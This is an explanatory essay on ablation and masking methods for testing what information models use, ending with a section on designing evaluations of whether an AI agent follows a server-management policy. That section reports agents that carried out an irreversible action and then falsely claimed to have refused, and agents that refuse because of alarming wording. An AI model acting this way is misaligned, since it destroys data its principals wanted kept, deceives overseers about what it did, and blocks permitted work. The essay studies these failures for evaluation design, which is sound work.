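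The original definition of a BAPO had a loophole that had to be closed before anyone could work out how much reasoning would be enough. If an input contains the same text twice, any split leaves a complete copy on one side. Since *f* and *h* have unlimited computing power, one of them can solve the whole problem from that copy and pass on a one-bit answer. A BAPO could therefore solve any yes-or-no problem by copying out the question. The revised definition closes this loophole by requiring that a BAPO with the same limits can also compute the summary.

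Their experiments used GPT-5.2 on inputs of up to 101 items, with 500 examples of each problem at each size. With reasoning turned off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. The negative controls were two easy problems, finding the largest number in a list and telling whether two bit strings were equal, which GPT-5.2 solved almost perfectly without reasoning.

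Limiting the written reasoning also cuts information flow. With the model's internal reasoning turned off, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to solve the problems in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On reachability and the number-matching problem, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words gave nearly perfect scores even at the largest size. The experiment was less informative for the task of comparing ones with zeros, because the model often refused to count step by step or immediately gave a wrong total.

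### Messages between agents

Another way to measure how much information a task needs to pass on is to divide the input among several agents and count their messages. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, did this for *w* agents that each receive an equal share of the input and send one token per message. They proved how the minimum number of messages grows for three kinds of task:

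| Task | Messages needed | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact | constant | constant |
| Keep track of a changing state, such as parity | proportional to *w* | about N/w steps, for an input of length N |
| Follow a chain of *k* facts | proportional to *k* | about *k* steps |

To find the parity of 11100100, four agents can each compute the parity of two bits, getting 0, 1, 1 and 0. The first sends its result to the second, and the third sends its result to the fourth. The second and fourth agents each combine the result they received with their own and get 1. The second then sends its 1 to the fourth, which gets a final answer of 0. This takes three messages, and the first two can be sent at the same time.

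Following a chain is different because each question depends on the last answer. To find the friend of b's boss, the agents have to find out that the boss is a before they can look for a's friend. Adding agents lets the system handle more facts, but in the worst case it doesn't shorten the chain.

This set-up also gives a precise positive control. If one agent's message about a random bit string never arrives, the system can't exceed 50% accuracy on parity. In a look-up task, losing one agent's message matters only when that agent has the needed fact, so with ten agents about 90% of answers could still be correct.

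Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on the look-up task by hiding a sentence at 11 depths in texts of 11 lengths, up to 100,000 words. Agents that each read part of the text found the sentence every time in 119 of the 121 combinations of depth and length. A baseline that gave the whole text to the model several times and took the most common answer did so in 107.

Passing partial results between agents also beat this voting method on parity, and the gap widened with string length. Accuracy with voting fell on longer strings even though every copy of the model received all the bits. A low parity score can therefore mean that a model can't do the computation, even when nothing blocks the flow of information.

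### Local steps and global solutions

A method can be exact even if each of its steps uses only nearby information. For example, a maze solver can mark the starting cell, then repeatedly mark every open cell next to a marked one. After enough rounds, it will have marked exactly the cells reachable from the start. Each step is local, but the method isn't a local heuristic because it leaves out nothing the answer depends on. Blocking communication between distant cells within a round wouldn't change the result, but stopping after ten rounds would make the method miss any exit 30 steps away.

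Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, looked for this kind of computation in two small models that solve puzzles by applying the same transformer modules again and again. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has separate modules for a high-level and a low-level internal state, while the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one module for both. The researchers added random noise to a model's numbers for one cell and measured how much the numbers for every cell changed. Their locality score is

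L = change in nearby cells / change in all cells

For mazes, "nearby" means at most one step along the path. In TRM's high-level state, 58.0% of the change fell nearby, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. From one high-level cycle to the next, the share was only 3.9%, so the effect had spread over most of the maze. This fits the researchers' account that local updates accumulate into a global solution, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information that spreads to find the route.

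The result doesn't hold in TRM's low-level state, where only 0.032 of the change was nearby. The score also counts the cell that received the noise, so part of the 0.580 may be the disturbance remaining in that cell.

In Sudoku, "nearby" means in the same three-by-three box. The high-level scores were 0.374 for HRM and 0.193 for TRM, compared with 0.111 by chance. But when the researchers excluded each cell's effect on itself, the noise affected cells in the same box, row or column about as much as expected by chance. The evidence for local updates is therefore much weaker in Sudoku than in mazes.

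### Long Range Arena

*Long Range Arena* (2020) is a benchmark meant to test how well models capture long-range dependencies, but several of its tasks turned out to need little distant information. Its six tasks have inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 elements. In one, the model receives a film review one character at a time and must classify it as positive or negative. In another, Pathfinder, the model receives a picture as a single row of pixels and must determine whether a dashed line connects two dots.

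Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, tested five of the tasks with convolutional networks of four or six layers. They varied the width of the filters to control how far information could travel. With five-wide filters, each layer reaches two elements to either side, so after four layers a unit depends on just 17 characters of a review. The table compares these networks with MEGA, the best model at the time:

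| Task | 5-wide filters | 31-wide | 61-wide | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify film reviews | 89.0% | 89.3% | 85.4% | 90.4% |
| Decide whether one paper cites another | 90.3% | 89.5% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| ListOps (nested operations on digits) | 45.2% | 52.9% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Classify small photographs | 46.6% | 79.8% | 83.6% | 90.4% |
| Pathfinder | 51.8% | 51.2% | 72.3% | 96.0% |

On the film reviews, the network with five-wide filters retains 96% of MEGA's advantage over guessing. It works much like a BagNet for text. Words such as "awful" and "wonderful" are often enough to classify a review, wherever they appear.

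Pathfinder comes closest to a working positive control. Accuracy stays near 50% until the filters are 61 wide, and even then the network retains only 48% of MEGA's above-chance score. The researchers describe 61-wide filters as close to the best results on all the tasks, which overstates the Pathfinder result. The distances are also partly due to the format, because the pictures are 32 pixels wide and flattened into a row, which puts vertically adjacent pixels 32 places apart.

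ListOps shows how guessing can hide a failed control. A typical problem is to find the smallest of several numbers, some of which are the results of other operations. The smallest is often 0 and the largest is often 9, so guessing 0, 4 or 9 according to the outermost operation scores about 36%, as much as the best early transformers. Miralles-González and colleagues found that even a transformer with about 63% accuracy was guessing when the outermost operation was a sum modulo 10 (the last digit of the sum). Like parity, this operation depends on every number, since changing any one of them to a different digit changes the answer.

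The benchmark influenced which designs researchers considered good at long-range tasks. Early transformers did poorly, and a new type of network, S4, raised the best average from 59% to 86%. But *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2023) improved transformers' scores by making their attention smoother and more local. Amos, Berant and Gupta matched S4 with ordinary transformers by first training them to fill in missing parts of the task data. Miralles-González and colleagues raised the transformer average on five tasks from 54% to 86% with better position information and training methods that reduce overfitting. Much of the original gap therefore came from differences in how efficiently the models learned from limited data.

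Miralles-González and colleagues recommend artificial tasks for future benchmarks, because designers can control how far apart the necessary information is. *LRIM* is a benchmark of this kind for networks that process graphs. Its tasks are based on the Ising model, a standard physical model of magnetism, so its designers can prove that the answers depend on distant nodes.

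## What a surviving or collapsing score proves

Retraining a model without long-range information flow gives evidence about the test, while masking a trained model gives evidence about that model. BagNets showed that small patches are enough for much of ImageNet, but their scores alone could not show whether ResNet-50 classifies images the same way. When Gema and colleagues disabled 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, its NoLiMa score fell to zero. This showed that Qwen3-8B relies on those heads for the test, but not whether another model could answer the questions differently.

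Deleting part of the input gives evidence about the test if researchers train a new model on what is left, as with hypothesis-only classifiers, and about an existing model if they give it the shortened input.

| Outcome | Strongest conclusion | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained model keeps its score | A model can pass this much of the test without the missing information | Models with the full input may use that information anyway |
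| A retrained model loses its score | This kind of model, trained this way, did not learn to pass without the missing information | Better training might help, or the cut may have removed a superficial cue |
| A masked model keeps its score | This model can answer these questions without the blocked connection | It may use the connection when it is open, or the information may arrive by another route |
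| A masked model loses its score | The mask interferes with how this model answers these questions | The mask may have put the model in an unfamiliar state, or removed a superficial cue |

Some of these alternatives were mentioned earlier. A model may work out a missing question from its answer options, and later layers may compensate for a disabled head. A retrained model may need more training, as the mathematics models with narrow attention windows did.

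### Models that could ignore the premise

In natural language inference, a classifier given only the hypothesis does much better than guessing, which led many researchers to doubt models trained on the full data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) respond in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* with a thought experiment about a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if half of each example is missing, but may still learn to do the task properly when given the whole example.

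One copy of the language model RoBERTa, trained on only the hypotheses in SNLI, scored 70%. Another copy, trained on the premises too, scored 91%. The second model must therefore use the premise on some questions, but it might still ignore the premise wherever the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the answer.

To find out, they chose questions that were likely to contain such a cue, because either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered them correctly. They then rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. In one question, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, so the hypothesis contradicts it. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that relies on the hypothesis alone would still answer "contradiction".

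On 300 edited SNLI questions, the full model averaged 73%. It scored 90% on edits like the one with the ox, but only 42% on edits that turned a neutral pair into one where the premise supports the hypothesis. On 300 questions from a related task, it scored about 75%. The word-based model scored 16% and 24% on the two sets, so the edits had not simply added obvious new cues.

The full model therefore used the premise on most questions where it could have ignored it. The "they don't" in the title is too strong, since the model got about a quarter of the edited questions wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude more cautiously that a strong partial-input baseline shows only that full models "might" be ignoring the context.

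How often models change their answers when the premise is replaced depends on the data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* describes an automatic version of the test, which swaps in the premise of another example chosen at random. The new premise is usually unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "supports" or "contradicts" should change its answer. On MNLI, another large inference dataset, the models did so only 47 to 82% of the time. On three reading-comprehension datasets, they did so more than 95% of the time.

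The partial-input baselines would have suggested the opposite. They beat the most common answer by 20 to 30 points on MNLI and by 32 to 71 points on the reading tests. Ordinary accuracy can be just as uninformative. Adding mismatched pairs to the training data of one model, T5-large, raised the share of changed answers on MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. (The swap test has a gap of its own. A model that only checks whether the two texts share words would pass it, because random pairs share few.)

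### Cues that appear only in combination

A partial-input baseline that fails can be misleading too. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a dataset in which neither sentence gives away the label but the two together do. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

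| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | supports | neutral | contradicts |
| **C in the premise** | contradicts | supports | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradicts | supports |

In the extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine pairs. B occurs once with each label, so a model that has only the hypothesis can't beat 33%. Neither can a model that has only the premise. A model with both can score 100% by memorising the nine combinations, without understanding any of the sentences.

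The code is a three-valued version of parity. A, C and E stand for 0, 1 and 2, and so do B, F and D. The two numbers are added and the sum is divided by three. A remainder of 0 means "supports", 1 means "contradicts" and 2 means "neutral". Cutting the connection between premise and hypothesis would reduce any model to guessing, which would prove that the task needs information from both, but not that it needs the intended reasoning.

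Feng and colleagues also found a cue of this kind in SNLI itself. Their classifier scored 70.1% with only the hypothesis and 88.3% with the full input. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the questions the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one of those questions, the hypothesis says a young boy is crying, and the added noun is "camera". People in SNLI's photo captions tend to smile at cameras, so the model correctly answered "contradiction" without seeing any mention of a smile.

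Filtering a benchmark's questions until a partial-input baseline fails can leave other cues in place. SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, used wrong answers chosen to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. Feng and colleagues point out that BERT, a stronger language model, then solved the benchmark easily with the full input.

### Scores that collapse because the input is unfamiliar

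When a trained model's score collapses, retraining can help show how much of the drop comes from missing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures scored 76.7% on undamaged pictures and 0.5% on damaged ones. New copies trained on damaged pictures scored 63.5%.

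Guessing would score 0.1%, so retention is 83% with retraining and less than 1% without it. The damaged pictures still held enough information for a score of 63.5%, so missing information can explain at most 13 points of the original network's 76-point drop. The rest came from the network's inability to handle a kind of picture it had never seen.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining has its own limits. The retrained network is a different model and may use pixels that the original ignored. If the same information appears in several places, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed.

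Another safeguard is to compare the cut with a random one of the same size, but the shape of the random cut also matters. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels at random from photographs of birds and retrained the network each time. With 90% of the pixels gone, accuracy was 62.0% if the missing pixels were scattered and 5.3% if they formed one rectangle. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that show much the same thing, while removing a rectangle can hide the whole bird. If researchers hide one solid region and use scattered pixels as the control, almost any region will look important.

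O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, compared cuts with and without retraining in language models. They trained small models on Wikipedia text and altered a stretch of 512 tokens well before the words to be predicted. The share of useful information that an alteration removes is

A = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

where L is the model's average prediction loss with the altered stretch, the full stretch or no stretch at all. A is 0 if the alteration does no harm and 1 if the model might as well not have the stretch. It is the counterpart of retention, which equals 1 − A.

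With retraining, deleting everything but the nouns removed only 20% of the information useful for predicting the next 256 tokens. For the 256 tokens after that, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs slightly improved the predictions. The researchers suspect that the shorter text made the model less likely to memorise its training data.

They then made the same deletions in a model trained on ordinary text, and its predictions got much worse. This model had never been trained on text made up only of nouns. Its training had included text with earlier parts blanked out, so the blanks alone don't explain the drop. A model trained with the same deletions predicts well from just the nouns, but someone who saw only the second experiment might conclude that the model needs full sentences from hundreds of tokens back.

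The two methods agreed better on some kinds of shuffling. Reordering words within groups of three did fairly little harm under both methods, at least for the nearer tokens. But these percentages are shares of a small total, because lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. A small average can also hide a large effect on a few tokens, as it did with the chapter numbers in the Routing Transformer's books.

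### A cut that improves the score

Masking can also raise a model's score. *RIBOSPAN* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on RNA, whose sequences are made of four chemical "letters". It hid 15% of the letters and had each model fill them in from the letters on both sides. One model had trained on sequences of up to 1,024 letters, and another with the same design and data sources had trained on sequences of up to 10,240.

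The researchers tested both on sequences of 10,240 letters, first with full attention and then with a mask that let each position attend only to positions fewer than 1,024 places away. The last column assumes that guessing scores 25%.

| Longest training sequence | Full attention | Attention limited to 1,024 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 letters | 31.0% | 49.6% | 413% |
| 10,240 letters | 60.8% | 52.7% | 77% |

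The short-sequence model had never attended to positions so far away, and attending to them disrupted its predictions. Blocking them returned the model to conditions like those it was trained on. The long-sequence model loses eight points without the distant letters, which shows that they can help. Testing only the short-sequence model would suggest that they are useless or harmful.

Each score is an average over only ten sequences, but both effects are well outside the margin of error. Both models had the same questions and mask, so the opposite results must come from differences between the models. Retention above 100% also indicates that the uncut score was a poor measure of what the model could do.

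### Testing whether an agent follows a policy

These limits matter in safety evaluations because a correct refusal can have several causes. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers under a 20-rule policy, and one rule forbids deleting the temporary files on server 12. After about 3,000 tokens of routine work, someone asks the agent to "kill and destroy" those files, and it declines. The agent may have applied the rule, or it may have reacted to the alarming words, as safety judges react to apologies.

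*τ-bench* (2024) removed the policy from customer-service agents to see whether their behaviour changed. GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on shop tasks, where the rules are close to common sense. On airline tasks, where baggage allowances and other rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5's airline score fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, probably because it could hardly apply the rules even when it had them.

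A good test therefore needs arbitrary rules and an agent that can follow them. The rule about server 12 is arbitrary because nothing about the number suggests that its files are special. The intended path runs from that rule, near token 300, to the request, near token 3,300. The agent has to match the server and action in the request to the rule, then apply the rule's "must not" when deciding whether to run the command.

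Each request needs a matched version in which the policy permits the action. Only two words change, from "must not delete" to "may also delete". *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) uses such pairs for household robots and similar systems. In one pair, someone requests the same camera stream for the same recipient, and only the resident's consent differs. The paper argues for including both versions because two agents can behave identically on a test where a condition always holds, yet differ completely when it doesn't.

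The wording of the request should also vary. In one version, the agent is asked to kill and destroy the files, and in another it is politely asked to clear them. Two policies and two wordings for each of 100 rules give 400 prompts.

A mask stops every later token from attending to the rule, in every layer and head, so no other token can pass it along. If "must not" and "may also" are the same number of tokens long, the two versions of a prompt differ only in text that no later token can use. With random sampling turned off, the agent should respond identically to both, so any consistent difference means that information about the rule is still getting through. If the routine work comes from a recording, researchers also have to remove any note or summary in it that repeats the rule.

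In a commercial system that allows no masking, they can replace the rule with a neutral sentence of the same length.

For the random-cut control, researchers mask one of the other 19 rules, equally long and in one piece, and repeat this with several rules. A drop in the score would mean that masking itself disturbs the agent. For the positive control, every rule has a random four-digit reference number, and researchers ask the agent for the number of the rule about server 12. The agent should answer correctly without the cut and almost never with it. If it fails even without the cut, it can't retrieve a rule from 3,000 tokens back, so a failure on the main test may be unrelated to its willingness to follow the policy.

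The score should depend on the commands the agent runs, not only on what it writes. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

The following numbers are invented. The policy agent follows the rule, and the word agent reacts to alarming words. Each figure is how many of 100 requests an agent declines.

| Wording | Policy | Policy agent | Policy agent, rule masked | Word agent | Word agent, rule masked |
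|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | forbids | 95 | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| Alarming | permits | 5 | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| Polite | forbids | 95 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Polite | permits | 5 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

A careless test might contain only alarming requests that the policy forbids and polite ones that it permits. Both agents would score 95%. A classifier trained on the requests alone would also do very well, so the designers could spot the problem before running any agent on the test.

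On all 400 prompts, the policy agent still scores 95%, and the word agent scores 50%, no better than guessing. Masking the rule lowers the policy agent to 50%, so its retention is zero. The word agent stays at 50%, and its retention is undefined because it had no above-chance score to lose. In this design, the matched cases are enough to show that the word agent doesn't apply the rule. The mask adds evidence that the policy agent's success depends on the rule and not on another difference between the prompts.

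Real agents may do a bit of both. Suppose a third agent follows the policy 60% of the time and reacts to the words the other 40%. It would decline 95, 41, 59 and 5 times in the four rows and score 77% overall, but still 95% on the careless test. Its refusals change by 54 points (95 − 41, or 59 − 5) when only the policy changes, and by 36 points when only the wording changes. These effects are 90 and 0 for the policy agent, and 0 and 90 for the word agent.

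Scoring whole pairs is a stricter measure. *AgentAbstain* counts a pair as correct only if the agent both acts when it should and declines when it should. An agent that always refuses scores zero. One that refuses at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5% on the benchmark's 263 pairs, which cover problems such as missing details and failed tools.

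The results before and after the cut also need comparing request by request. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for the error in an agent's work, uses the fact that a difference in accuracy equals gains minus losses. On the 100 alarming and forbidden requests, the policy agent's correct refusals fall from 95 to 40. That could mean 57 correct refusals lost and 2 gained. A random cut might produce 3 losses and 2 gains, about what running the same test twice could produce. If a cut had no effect, losses and gains should be about equally common, so a split of 57 to 2 would be practically impossible.

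Even this design can't yet distinguish an agent that understands the rule from one that only matches words. Suppose a fourth agent declines whenever "must not" appears in the same rule as the server number from the request. It would do as well as the policy agent on all 400 prompts, and masking the rule would reduce it to guessing too. The agent can detect its cue only by combining two distant parts of the input, as with the code words in Feng and colleagues' dataset.

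The remedy is to add rules in which the same words mean something different, such as "agents must not delay deleting the temporary files on server 12". The policy agent should delete the files, and the word-matching agent would decline. If each agent followed its method 95% of the time, the policy agent would score 95% on these cases and the word-matching agent would score 5%.
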